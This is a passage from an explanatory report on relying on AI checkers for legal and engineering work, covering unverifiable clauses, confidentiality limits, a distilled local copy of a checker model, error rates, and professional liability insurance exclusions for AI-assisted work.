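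Neither a model nor a person can check a clause against a standard the firm has not bought. The check should then return "cannot decide", and an engineer should not seal a design that depends on that clause. Confidentiality can cause a similar gap, because SB 574 forbids lawyers to enter confidential information into AI systems that do not restrict access to it, and a draft brief may contain a lot of such information. Demir tested a way around this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Training took 90 minutes on one workstation, and the copy was right 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 percent for Jev. A firm could run the copy on its own hardware without sending client material outside, but the copy repeats Jev's mistakes.

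A signer can let software check whether a provision exists if the registry is complete and gives dates. The measured error rates for checking the claim attached to each provision are too high for the signer to skip the reading. A checker is still useful for deciding what to read first and for catching what the signer missed. Reading the sources before seeing the checker's flags takes longer, but makes the flags less likely to influence the reading.

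### Insurance

Professional liability insurance, also called errors-and-omissions cover, pays claims by clients who lost money through a professional's negligence. These policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so an insured lawyer may still have to pay the penalty for a false citation personally, and insurance cannot restore a suspended license.

Using AI may also affect whether insurance covers a claim it would normally cover. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. An exclusion that broad could apply to a memo that misreads a regulation just because a language model drafted the memo, and perhaps also to one that a person wrote and a model checked. A firm that plans to rely on an automated checker should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers work that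 AI has drafted or checked, and keep a record of who read which source before signing.
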